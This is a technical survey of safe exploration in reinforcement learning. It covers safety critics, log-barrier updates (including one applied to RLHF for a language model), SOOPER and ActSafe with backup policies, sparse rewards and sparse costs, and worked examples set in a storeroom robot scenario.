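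### Critics that veto actions

A robot with a camera or dozens of joints has too many possible states to certify each one as safe. Many methods for such robots instead learn a *safety critic*, a function that predicts future cost, or the chance of harm, from a state and an action. A filter then uses the critic to check each action before the robot carries it out.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a well-known example, trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure after a given action. The training raises the estimate for actions that the policy favours but the data do not cover, so the critic tends to overestimate the risk. When the policy proposes an action, the program accepts it if the estimate is below a threshold and otherwise draws another action from the policy. With a threshold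 of 0.1, for example, the program would reject a sharp turn rated at 0.3 and accept a gentler one rated at 0.05.

Such a critic corrects for the underestimation that Gao and colleagues found in ordinary cost critics. But like those critics, it learns about failure only from examples of it, which come from the agent's own failures, a simulator or old records.

A filter can also block useful exploration, as a zero budget can. If a few fast collisions lead the critic to rate every action in a useful aisle above the threshold, the filter rejects all of those actions, and the robot never collects the data on slow driving that would lower the estimate. Training the critic to be conservative makes such false alarms more likely.

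The action that replaces a rejected one also matters. Wendl and colleagues tested SAILR, which intervenes when an action looks much riskier than those of a *backup policy*, a cautious policy available before learning starts. The task was to steer Safety Gym's Point robot to a goal half the usual size, and learning started from a policy trained on the normal goal. SAILR, whose backup policy simply braked, stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, which used the policy trained on the normal goal as its backup.

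Braking keeps the robot safe but does not bring it closer to the goal. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of braking. Two other versions, one with each kind of backup policy, had to learn the task from scratch, and neither succeeded within the 200-episode limit. A good starting policy was therefore important for learning as well as for safety.

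### Keeping each update inside the limit

A filter checks individual actions. Log-barrier methods instead check each change to the policy, so that every new policy stays within the budget. They start from a policy that is already inside it and maximise

J_r(π) + η log(d − J_c(π))

The *margin* d − J_c(π) is the amount by which the policy stays below the budget. Its logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, so the second term pushes the policy back more strongly the closer it gets to the limit. The designer chooses the strength η of this barrier.

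In the two-path example, the robot maximises 6 + 4p + η log(0.1 − 0.2p). The best value is p = 0.5 − 0.25η, which gives a return of 8 − η. A smaller η weakens the barrier, so the robot earns more but has a smaller safety margin. With η = 0.4, it takes the short path 40% of the time and earns 7.6, with a margin of 0.02. With η = 0.1, it takes the short path 47.5% of the time and earns 7.9, with a margin of 0.005.

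The algorithm also has to restrict the step size, because a large update could take the policy past the limit despite the barrier. Choosing a safe step size requires knowing how quickly the cost can change as the policy changes. If each update may use up at most half the margin, a robot that starts on the long path, with a margin of 0.1, can raise p to at most 0.25 in its first update.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this method in November in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system, often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Their method trains the system to give more helpful outputs while keeping their average harmlessness above a threshold. The margin is now the amount by which harmlessness exceeds that threshold.

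The algorithm receives no numerical rewards or costs, only binary judgments of whether an output is acceptable and which of two outputs is better. It uses the proportions of these answers to estimate the margin and the effects of changing the policy. When the margin is small, a small error in estimating it greatly changes how strongly the barrier pushes, so the algorithm uses a cautious lower bound on the margin.

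To find improvements, the algorithm makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and asks evaluators to compare the outputs of the changed and unchanged policies. It runs both with the same random seed so that most differences in output come from the change. People see the outputs of these trial policies too, so they must also be safe. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier log-barrier method by Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) guaranteed safety only for the main sequence of policies and needed explicit rewards and costs.

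Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in the main sequence has a margin of at least cη and every trial policy has a margin of at least cη/2. The constant c falls exponentially with the number of constraints, from at best about 0.08 for one constraint to at best about 0.00001 for three. The number of human answers needed grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, so halving ε multiplies the number of answers by 256.

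In practice, the margins were much larger than guaranteed. On an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, the smallest margin of any trial policy was about 0.05 over ten runs of 2,000 updates. A primal-dual method earned more reward, but about two-thirds of its policies broke a constraint.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The log-barrier method raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the smallest estimated margin over three runs was 0.025. The primal-dual method raised it to 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were outside the limit.

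Neither experiment involved people. In the language-model test, the program simulated the answers of 256 evaluators using scores from two other models. At the stated batch sizes, a full run of 300 updates requires more than 150 million such answers. Chen and colleagues also trained only eight of the model's parameters. The results support the idea that a log barrier can prevent the constraint violations that occur in primal-dual training, but the method is far from practical for real human feedback.

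Wendl and colleagues raise the more general concern that methods which only keep each update feasible often neglect how to collect informative data. A robot may stay within its budget but never visit the aisle where it would discover a better route.

### SOOPER: explore until the backup policy is needed

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) to seek out such data while staying within the budget. The robot explores with a learning policy and switches to the backup policy when the next action could make the episode exceed the budget.

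To predict that cost, SOOPER learns a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. The model also estimates its *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Ideally, the algorithm would judge safety by the worst outcome still consistent with the data, an approach known as *pessimism*. Searching through every plausible model for the worst one is intractable, so SOOPER uses the model's average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

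Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(c(s_t, a_t) + wσ(s_t, a_t))]

Here σ is the epistemic uncertainty and w is its weight. The sum covers the proposed action and every action the backup policy would take afterwards. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if w is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst plausible model.

#### The switching rule

If the robot has already incurred a discounted cost of C_t in the current episode, it carries out the proposed action only if

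C_t + γᵗQ(s_t, a_t) < d

Otherwise the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 25, and the cost so far is 18. If the predicted remaining cost is 6, the total is 24 and the robot may go ahead, but if it is 8, the total is 26 and the backup policy takes over.

The prediction of 8 might consist of an expected cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 3. If data from later episodes reduces the penalty to 1, the prediction falls to 6 and the same action passes. The agent can therefore take a wider range of actions as its model improves, even with the same budget and backup policy.

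The rule works because each check includes the cost expected if the backup policy takes over immediately after the action. If the action passes, the robot can take it, switch to the backup policy at the next step, and still expect to finish within the budget. The same reasoning applies at every step until the switch. At the start, the backup policy is within the budget by assumption.

Because the limit is on expected cost, a single episode can still exceed it. In the example, the backup policy might take over at a cost of 18, with 6 more expected, and the episode could still end at 30.

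#### Learning from imagined episodes

SOOPER trains the learning policy inside the world model, where dangerous actions do no damage. When an imagined action fails the cost check, the episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have collected from that point.

Suppose a route earns 5 before it triggers the backup policy, which would then earn another 3. The agent counts that route as worth 8. If another route earns 10 without triggering the backup policy, training favours the second route. The agent learns to avoid triggering the backup policy whenever it can earn more by itself, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate penalty. Since the constraint appears only as an early end to the episode, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier.

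The agent also gives itself an *intrinsic reward* for visiting states and actions where the world model is uncertain. Uncertainty therefore raises an action's reward but makes it less likely to pass the safety check. The agent explores the most uncertain places it can visit safely, and what it learns there lets it go further next time. Some earlier methods, including ActSafe, explore without the task reward first and learn the task afterwards, so they may perform poorly while exploring.

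To test whether ending imagined episodes matters, Wendl and colleagues trained an agent without it. On a cart-pole task and a simulated race car, the agent still incurred high costs because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the backup policy. In another test, they kept the switching rule but trained the policy with CRPO, the algorithm that alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost. The safety theorem still applies to this combination, but the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower reward.

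#### What the theorems assume

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that SOOPER runs has an expected cost within the budget. The regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment and grows with N. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), but the bound doesn't guarantee this if Γ grows faster or at the same rate.

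The theorems assume that the environment is smooth, with known constants, and that its randomness is Gaussian noise added to the next state. The model must also be *calibrated*, meaning the true dynamics lie within its error bounds for every state and action. The backup policy must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The regret theorem also requires that, from every state, the backup policy's expected cost be no higher than that of the best feasible policy. Suppose a robot has to cross a passage used by forklifts. The best policy crosses quickly, but a backup policy that brakes in the middle could cause a collision. The switching rule would then stop the robot from entering the passage, even though crossing quickly is safe. Without this assumption, SOOPER can still improve, but only towards the best policy that always lets the backup policy take over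 safely.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a set of robot control problems and a car-racing simulator. They trained each backup policy in a simulator with slightly different physics, then let the agent continue learning under the true physics. In the cart-pole task, for example, they varied the pole's length and the motor's strength. For the car, the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

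The SOOPER paper compares SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, all starting from the same policy. Each experiment used five random seeds, and each measurement averaged 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each task it matched or exceeded the reward of every other method that stayed within the budget. The paper plots these results without listing the values.

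In the image-based cart-pole test, the agent had to swing a pole upright without moving the cart too far to either side. It saw three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. SOOPER stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. Wendl and colleagues had already trained an *encoder*, a network that compresses images into short vectors, along with a policy in a simulator with different physics. SOOPER learned its world model from those vectors, so it did not have to learn to interpret the images while staying safe.

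In another test, the backup policy came from recorded data instead of a simulator. The data consisted of 2 million steps from Safety Gym's Point Goal task. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and outperformed the other three methods.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre increased with the car's kinetic energy. The controls and position measurements had delays. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

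Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a backup policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved the reward and stayed within the budget. But the policy that had collected the data came from the simulator, so the second experiment still depended on the simulator for safety.

### Where the guarantee weakens in practice

The experiments support the method, but they don't meet the conditions of the theorem. The table compares the two.

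| Condition in the theorem | What the experiments used |
|---|---|
| Error bounds that contain the true dynamics everywhere | Disagreement among several neural networks |
| Known smoothness constants, which determine the weight w | A weight chosen as a setting |
| An exact penalised cost estimate | A neural critic after a fixed number of updates |
| Gaussian noise added to the next state | Varied disturbances, including delays on the real car |
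| A backup policy that is safe under every plausible model | A policy trained to be cautious in simulation or on recorded data |

The error bounds are probably the weakest point. SOOPER trains an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all predict the next state, and treats the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Suppose every recorded episode took place on a dry floor, and all the networks predict that the robot will stop in about 20 centimetres on wet tiles. The spread is then close to zero, so the safety check adds almost no penalty, even if the real stopping distance is 60 centimetres.

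Designers can rescale the uncertainty to match the errors on data held back from training. This helps in familiar conditions, but the held-back data come from places the robot has already been, so they may not reveal an error on the wet tiles.

The value of the weight w used in practice has no theoretical backing either. The theorem's formula multiplies several factors, including γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a four-dimensional state, the factors that depend on these two values multiply to 297. Even if all the others were 1, an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add about 30 to the predicted cost. That exceeds a budget of 25, so the backup policy would take over immediately. Wendl and colleagues instead tried a range of weights on the cart-pole task. Larger weights kept the cost within the budget more reliably and reduced performance only slightly.

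They also tested SOOPER with noise that broke the Gaussian assumption, adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to each motor command, which ranges from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates a different kind of noise, but it doesn't test whether the ensemble detects unfamiliar conditions.

Another difference is that the theorem limits the discounted cost, while the simulated experiments measured the undiscounted cost, which is stricter. But they averaged it over only 128 episodes, too few to reveal rare accidents.

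### Where a backup policy comes from

Someone has to produce SOOPER's backup policy first, so much of the safety problem moves to that earlier stage. A designer can sometimes write the policy by hand, such as a rule to brake, but that works only if stopping is safe. A car on a motorway or a drone in flight needs a better policy.

For most of their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR, which trains a policy across many versions of a simulator. It adds to the cost wherever the versions predict different outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulator may be wrong. SPiDR accounts only for conditions that the designer thought to vary. If no version includes a wet floor, it won't add to the cost for uncertainty about how the robot brakes on one.

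Wendl and colleagues also tried three backup policies with different degrees of caution on a harder Safety Gym task. All three stayed within the budget but earned different rewards. SOOPER reached the best performance from each, so a safe backup policy can be enough even if it earns less reward.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train a similar policy before the task is known. This policy, the *safe guide*, learns in a laboratory or simulator, where harmful events are acceptable, and receives the safety cost but no task reward. When the real task begins, the guide collects the first data safely. A second policy, the student, learns the task from these data and initially imitates the guide. The guide has less influence as the student becomes safer.

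Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in training is also safe in the real task if the two settings have the same actions, the training budget is no larger than the real one, and the information available in training is enough to determine the future cost of every action. For example, a guide may need to know only the positions of the robot and a hazard, while the student also needs to know the position of the goal. If the real floor is more slippery than the laboratory's, the last condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

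A guide trained only to avoid cost could stay safe by standing still, which would teach the student very little. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the guide for moving to states that differ from the previous one, so that it visits a wider range of states within its budget. The student's first data are then varied as well as safe.

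## Why sparse rewards make safe exploration harder

A backup policy can keep a robot within its budget from the first episode, but the robot still has to learn its task. A sparse reward signals only success, so the robot learns nothing about the task until it first succeeds. Designers use sparse rewards because checking whether a robot has docked is much easier than scoring a failed attempt.

### A long search multiplies small risks

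Suppose the robot reaches the dock only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. It chooses at random, and the reward is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. An episode succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so the first success takes about a million episodes on average. If each episode has a 1% chance of harm, the robot causes about 10,000 harmful events on average before its first reward. After 2²⁰ episodes, it still has a 37% chance of never having succeeded.

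With feedback after every choice, the robot would need at most two tries per choice, or 40 in all. Even if each try took a whole episode, the expected number of harmful events would be 0.4.

A budget per episode does not prevent the 10,000 harmful events. If each event has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy with a 1% chance of harm per episode uses a tenth of the budget, so the robot satisfies the constraint however many episodes the search takes.

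Extra caution can even increase the total number of harmful events. Suppose a stricter safety filter cuts the chance of harm to 0.1% per episode but often blocks the correct turn at five of the 20 junctions, so the robot takes the correct turn at each of those five a quarter of the time instead of half. The search becomes 2⁵ = 32 times longer, and the robot causes about 34,000 harmful events before it first succeeds. A filter that always blocked the wrong turn at those five junctions would instead cut the search to 1/32 of its original length.

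Before the first reward, many algorithms do little better than random search. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration as two classical strategies that explore too inefficiently when feedback is sparse. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, so if every estimate is zero, all actions are equally likely.

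### Learning to stand still

The agent incurs costs from the start, while its reward is still zero. Maximising r − λc then means minimising λc, and the surest way to do that is to stay still.

The equations for the two-path example show how this happens. Let q be the probability that the robot leaves its corner in an episode. Leaving has an expected cost of 0.2, because the robot drives badly at first, and the budget is again 0.1. The robot has never reached the dock, so leaving has earned nothing. If q and the price λ follow their slopes continuously, then

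dq/dt = −0.2λ

dλ/dt = 0.2q − 0.1

In the earlier example, the first equation also had a positive term, which came from the reward. Without it, q can only fall. If the robot starts by leaving every time, with λ = 0, the solution is

q = 0.5 + 0.5 cos(0.2t)

λ = 0.5 sin(0.2t)

The penalty rises until q has dropped to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when q does. The robot then never leaves its corner. Leaving is no longer penalised, but the data contain no reason to leave either. If the robot instead starts by leaving in 80% of episodes, it settles at 20%. Random noise in the actions may occasionally push it out, but each collision raises the penalty again.

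One lucky success may not reverse this. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps ahead is worth 0.007, while a collision ten steps ahead counts as 0.90. Bista recommends checking whether the reward arrives later than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. Two other checks are whether a random policy ever receives a reward and whether a hand-written expert can solve the task.

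Starting from a very safe policy may make the final policy more conservative. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) considers tasks in which a system must reach a target and avoid unsafe states, and receives a reward only at the end, if it succeeds. Its learning method starts with the safest policy it can find, then moves towards one that balances safety against running costs. The resulting routes were conservative, and the paper gives the safe starting point as a possible reason.

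### Choosing which boundary to test

An agent that does keep moving may still explore in the wrong place. Suppose the robot has certified the middle of the storeroom as safe, four aisles lead out of it, and one goes to the dock. Certifying an aisle takes 300 episodes. With a reward for progress, the robot can start with the aisle that points towards the dock. With a sparse reward, all four look alike, so it certifies 2.5 aisles on average, which takes 750 episodes.

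An agent that only maximises reward may never extend its safe set. If every policy in the set earns zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one that goes near the edge. Wendl and colleagues point out that data from places with low predicted reward can still help to show that a better policy elsewhere is safe.

### How ActSafe explores

The usual remedy for sparse rewards is an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, like the one in SOOPER. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the common formula:

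r = r_task + β r_intrinsic

Here β is the weight of the bonus. Some methods base the bonus on prediction error or uncertainty, and others on whether the agent has already visited a state in the current episode. Either way, the agent gets feedback long before its first success.

An agent that earns an exploration bonus for prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture. A bonus based on epistemic uncertainty is better, since that uncertainty shrinks as the agent gathers data. But any such bonus creates a safety problem, because the places an agent knows least about include the dangerous ones.

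ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, combines the bonus with pessimism about cost. Its idealised version repeats these steps:

1. The agent fits a model of the environment to all its data, with error bounds.
2. For each policy in its safe set, it works out the highest expected cost under any model within those bounds.
3. It adds new policies to the safe set if they are similar enough to a policy that stays well below the budget.
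4. It runs the safe policy whose episode should pass through the most uncertain states and actions.

After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximises the task reward, still within the safe set.

The rule for adding a policy π is that some policy π′ already in the set must satisfy

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P is the worst-case cost from step 2, and D is an upper bound on how much more π could cost than π′. Suppose the budget is 25 and P(π′) is 18. A policy with D = 5 can join, since 18 + 5 = 23, but one with D = 9 cannot, since 18 + 9 = 27. If further data lower P(π′) to 15, the second policy's total falls to 24 and it can join too. Reducing uncertainty about known policies therefore makes new ones available, even if the agent has never received a task reward.

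### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that, after enough episodes, the agent can choose a policy whose return is within ε of the best in a certain reachable set. This set contains the policies that the agent could certify in h rounds of expansion if it knew the costs to within ε. The required number of episodes grows as

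(h + 1)T⁶/ε²

multiplied by terms that measure how much there is to learn. T is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 64. The bound is finite only if those other terms grow slowly enough as data accumulate.

The assumptions are much like SOOPER's: at least one safe policy to start from, smooth dynamics and costs with known constants, Gaussian noise, and dynamics regular enough for valid error bounds.

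The bound does not depend on how often the reward occurs, because the agent ignores the reward while it explores. However, the theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward function. A robot that knows the dock gives a reward of 1 can use its model to plan a route there before it has ever docked, but if it has to learn the reward from experience, it cannot do this until it has happened to dock once.

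The reachable set may also leave out the best policy. Suppose a legged robot has to cross a gap. Standing still is safe and so is a running jump at full speed, but at every speed in between the robot falls in. An agent that extends its safe set in small steps will never get from standing still to the full-speed jump. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same limitation, since its guarantee covers only policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

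### ActSafe in experiments

The first tests used a pendulum and a cart-pole, with a Gaussian process as the model. The agent explored for ten episodes without a task reward and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. It incurred a cost when the pendulum turned too fast or the cart moved too far from the centre.

ActSafe incurred no cost while it explored. A version that used only the model's average prediction incurred costs, as did OPAX, which explores for information without a safety limit. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the other two.

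For tasks with images, the safe set is too complicated to compute. Like SOOPER, the practical version instead uses the disagreement within an ensemble of world models. It treats this disagreement as the intrinsic reward and also adds a weighted version of it to the cost. A log-barrier method keeps the policy within the cost limit.

In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues tested this version on Safety Gym with the Point robot, a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode and 5 million training steps. They compared it with CPO and with two other methods that learn world models, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag. ActSafe greatly reduced constraint violations on all tasks but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. When they replaced the log barrier with an augmented Lagrangian method, the agent exceeded the budget during training, so the pessimistic model was not enough by itself.

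All these image experiments began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes) in which the agent did not have to be safe. This is only 4% of the training data, but it comes when the agent has had the least training. A real robot taking ten commands per second would drive unrestricted for about five and a half hours during the warm-up. As and colleagues compare this period to data collection under supervision. The image results are therefore evidence about safety only after the warm-up.

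A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a Safety Gym task and then continued in a version with different motor or floor settings. Without pessimism and the log barrier, the agent did not always stay safe after the change, though pessimism sometimes lowered the reward.

#### Sparse versions of Safety Gym

As and colleagues also changed the rewards of three Safety Gym tasks:

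| Task | Usual reward | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| Go to goal | Progress towards the goal, plus 1 on arrival | Progress counts only within 0.45 of the goal |
| Press button | Progress towards the button, plus 1 on arrival | 1 at the button and nothing elsewhere |
| Push box | Progress of the robot towards the box and of the box towards the goal, plus 1 on arrival | The robot's progress counts only within 0.5 of the box |

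The button task is the only one that rewards the robot solely for success. In the box task, the robot still earns a reward whenever it pushes the box closer to the goal.

ActSafe earned far more reward than a greedy version that collected data only by pursuing the task reward. It exceeded the budget once, in the first task. Both agents had the same warm-up, so the warm-up alone cannot explain the difference.

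A harder test required the agent to swing up a pole and keep the cart near the centre. The agent received a reward only when it did both, and large actions carried a penalty, which made inaction more attractive. It also incurred a cost whenever the cart went beyond a marked range. Exploring greedily failed, as did exploring with uniformly random actions. Adding an uncertainty bonus to the task reward produced a useful policy, but ActSafe did better.

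On this task the safety limit helped the search, because the reward required a centred cart and the constraint kept the cart near the centre. ActSafe explored for a million steps and then learned the task, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also spent time on unsafe states. If the dock were behind an aisle that the robot had not yet certified as safe, a safety limit would slow the search instead.

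### Deciding when to stop exploring

An intrinsic reward can distract the agent from its task. If the weighted bonus averages 0.01 per step, wandering through unfamiliar aisles for 200 steps earns 2, while docking earns 1, so the robot wanders even if it knows the way to the dock. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually tune the bonus weight β by hand and keep it fixed, although it strongly affects learning and its best value may change during training.

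ActSafe avoids the conflict by separating the two stages, but the designer still has to choose when to switch. If the robot switches too early, the safe set may not contain a route to the dock. If it switches too late, it wastes episodes on parts of the storeroom that it will never need. SOOPER uses a single objective for exploring and expanding, so there is no switch to time.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats exploration as a constraint. The agent considers only safe policies that should encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward overall already meets this minimum, the constraint has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets it.

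On a pendulum task, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports faster convergence with this rule than with ActSafe, which explored for the first three or five episodes. But the pendulum task gives a reward at every step. When rewards are very sparse, the model may predict no success under any safe policy. All safe policies then have the same predicted reward, and any that meets the threshold satisfies the rule. ActSafe would choose the most informative one, so it might do better in this case.

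### Supplying knowledge about the goal

Designers can also shorten the search by adding information about the task. *Reward shaping*, which the usual Safety Gym tasks use, rewards the robot for intermediate progress. Rewards for getting closer to the goal add up to the difference between the starting and final distances, so the robot cannot earn more by moving back and forth.

But the designer needs to know what counts as progress. Suppose the dock is 5 metres away, behind a long shelf. A robot that drives straight towards the dock earns 4 and stops at the shelf, 1 metre short. To get around the shelf, it must first move away from the dock and lose some of that reward. The shaped reward has also drawn the robot towards an obstacle. Bista describes a similar problem for drones that provide network coverage, which may never learn that flying away from a dense group of users to recharge gives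 better service in the long run.

Demonstrations give the agent examples of success before it explores. LS3, a method for robots with cameras, uses this approach. Even a partial demonstration can help: if it shows the first 15 of the 20 correct choices, finding the other five by random search takes about 32 episodes, compared with about a million to find all 20. But someone has to produce the demonstrations safely, and they may cover only one route.

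#### Learning from failed attempts

A robot can learn more from a sparse reward if it practises reaching many different goals. If it aims for one shelf and ends up at another, the program can store the attempt a second time, as a successful attempt to reach the second shelf. This technique, *hindsight relabelling*, provides rewards even when the robot rarely reaches its intended goal.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, trained two policies for a cart-pole and a drone. They first trained a safety policy in simulation for 2 million or 2.5 million steps. They then trained a second policy to reach different positions, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The safety policy took over if its critics predicted that, in the worst 10% of outcomes, recovery would be too slow or the state would be too close to failure.

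In the worst of 12 cart-pole runs, the agent left the permitted range of positions or angles 27 times in 500,000 steps of exploration. In the worst of nine drone runs, the agent did so seven times in a million steps. Some runs had no such mistakes. The cart-pole agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without the safety policy. Some goals lay near the edge of the permitted range, where the safety policy tended to intervene.

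The results depended heavily on the safety policy. One of the four cart-pole safety policies led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a single run. For the chosen cart-pole settings, all the mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means it took over too late. Making it intervene earlier eliminated the mistakes but kept the agent from reaching many goals.

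The method needs a simulator that can start from any state and a safety signal that shows how close the agent is to failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are similar everywhere. That is reasonable for balancing a pole, but a storeroom may contain hazards missing from the simulator. They ran the safe exploration phase in simulation too.

### False alarms that block exploration

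When rewards are sparse, a safety critic's false alarms can prevent the agent from succeeding even once. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) gives a clear example from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent had to cross one, two or three barriers of lava to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It saw an image of the whole grid and could turn left, turn right or move forward. The reward was zero until it reached the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode.

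The critic came from an earlier method that combines value functions from related tasks. It flags an action as unsafe if the action's value is below the average for that state. Suppose the three actions in a state have values of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95. The average is 0.92, so the critic flags the first two even if all three are safe. It flags at least one action in every state where the values are not all equal.

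When the critic flagged an action, the program had a 95% chance of replacing it with an unflagged one. If a route requires five flagged actions in a row, the agent completes all five in only about three of every 10 million attempts. In the experiments, the agent stayed near the start and earned no reward on any of the three grids. The critic's training tasks included two of these grids, so unfamiliar surroundings cannot fully explain the false alarms.

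Doan and colleagues added a check that applies the critic only when the current state is close to unsafe states the agent has visited, and otherwise lets the agent explore freely. A neural network compresses each image into 50 numbers and learns to place safe and unsafe states far apart. The program stores up to 100 examples of visited unsafe states and compares the current state with a sample of them.

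With this check, the agent explored the whole grid and earned the highest reward on the grids with one and three barriers. It stepped into lava more often than with the critic alone, but much less often than agents without a safety mechanism. Doan and colleagues used only three random seeds and trained each agent for 200,000 steps, and rewards varied widely on the two harder grids. The experiment is stronger evidence that false alarms can stop exploration than that this remedy will work elsewhere.

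False alarms can be hard to notice. If a filter replaces many different proposed actions with the same safe one, the policy may appear to be exploring while the robot repeats one action. Bista recommends recording the difference between the proposed and executed actions, which would reveal the problem.

### When the cost is sparse

Sparse feedback about safety can make a robot too cautious. Suppose a supervisor watches a 1,000-step episode and labels it "unsafe" at the end. The label doesn't identify which steps caused the problem. If the learning algorithm penalises every step equally, the robot may learn to avoid harmless actions too.

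*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses this with TraCeS, a method that learns from one safe or unsafe label per recorded sequence. The agent is not given the cost of each step or the budget. After each step, a neural network estimates the probability that the sequence is still safe, and the step's score is that probability divided by the previous one. For example, if the probability goes from 0.98 to 0.97 and then to 0.30, the scores for those two steps are 0.99 and 0.31, so TraCeS attributes most of the drop in safety to the second step.

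Multiplying all the scores gives the estimated probability that the whole sequence is safe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary constrained algorithm can treat the negative logarithm of each score as a cost. Low and Kumar set the limit so that the average estimated probability of safety is at least 0.9. The same action can be safe early in an episode and unsafe once most of the hidden budget is gone, so the network also compresses the history into a short vector that becomes part of the state.

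The TraCeS experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, with a hidden budget of 25 and eight random seeds per task. The table compares TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian, which is given the budget and the true cost of every step, on four tasks. Each pair of numbers shows average reward, then average cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TraCeS | Labelled sequences for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 43.2, 16.2 | 5,830 |
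| Car Circle 2 | 16.2, 28.3 | 15.2, 11.9 | 4,341 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,372, 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,611, 17.1 | 2,993 |

TraCeS finished with an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. Its reward was often close to PPO-Lagrangian's, but was 21% lower on HalfCheetah. A simpler model that estimated a separate cost for each step and an explicit budget was less reliable, with an average cost of 284 on Hopper. One reason is that adding the same amount to the estimated budget and the estimated total cost leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels cannot determine either one.

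Low and Kumar found that the step scores placed most of the blame on steps around or just after the point where the total cost passed 25. This matches the labels, which mark a sequence as unsafe once it passes that point. But if each collision has a cost of 1, each of the first 25 adds as much to the total as the one that exceeds the budget. The scores therefore show when a sequence became unsafe, but may not show which earlier decision made that likely.

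Before the agent started learning its task, Low and Kumar trained the safety model on existing labelled data until it was about 95% accurate. During training, the program requested new labels from a script, mainly for sequences the model was uncertain about. At one minute per label, a person would need about 67 hours to supply 4,000 labels. Rare harm would require many more, because if an accident happens once in 1,000 episodes, 4,000 labelled episodes contain only about four accidents.

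## Why image observations make safe exploration harder

Most of the agents described so far received the state as a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and distances to obstacles. A camera supplies pixels instead. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is the distance to the nearest shelf. The agent has to learn to extract that distance while it also learns the task and the safety limit.

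### Hazards out of view

Suppose the robot drives past a bucket and then has to reverse. The camera shows clear floor, just as it would if there were no bucket. A policy that uses only the current image has to act the same way in both situations, however long it trains.

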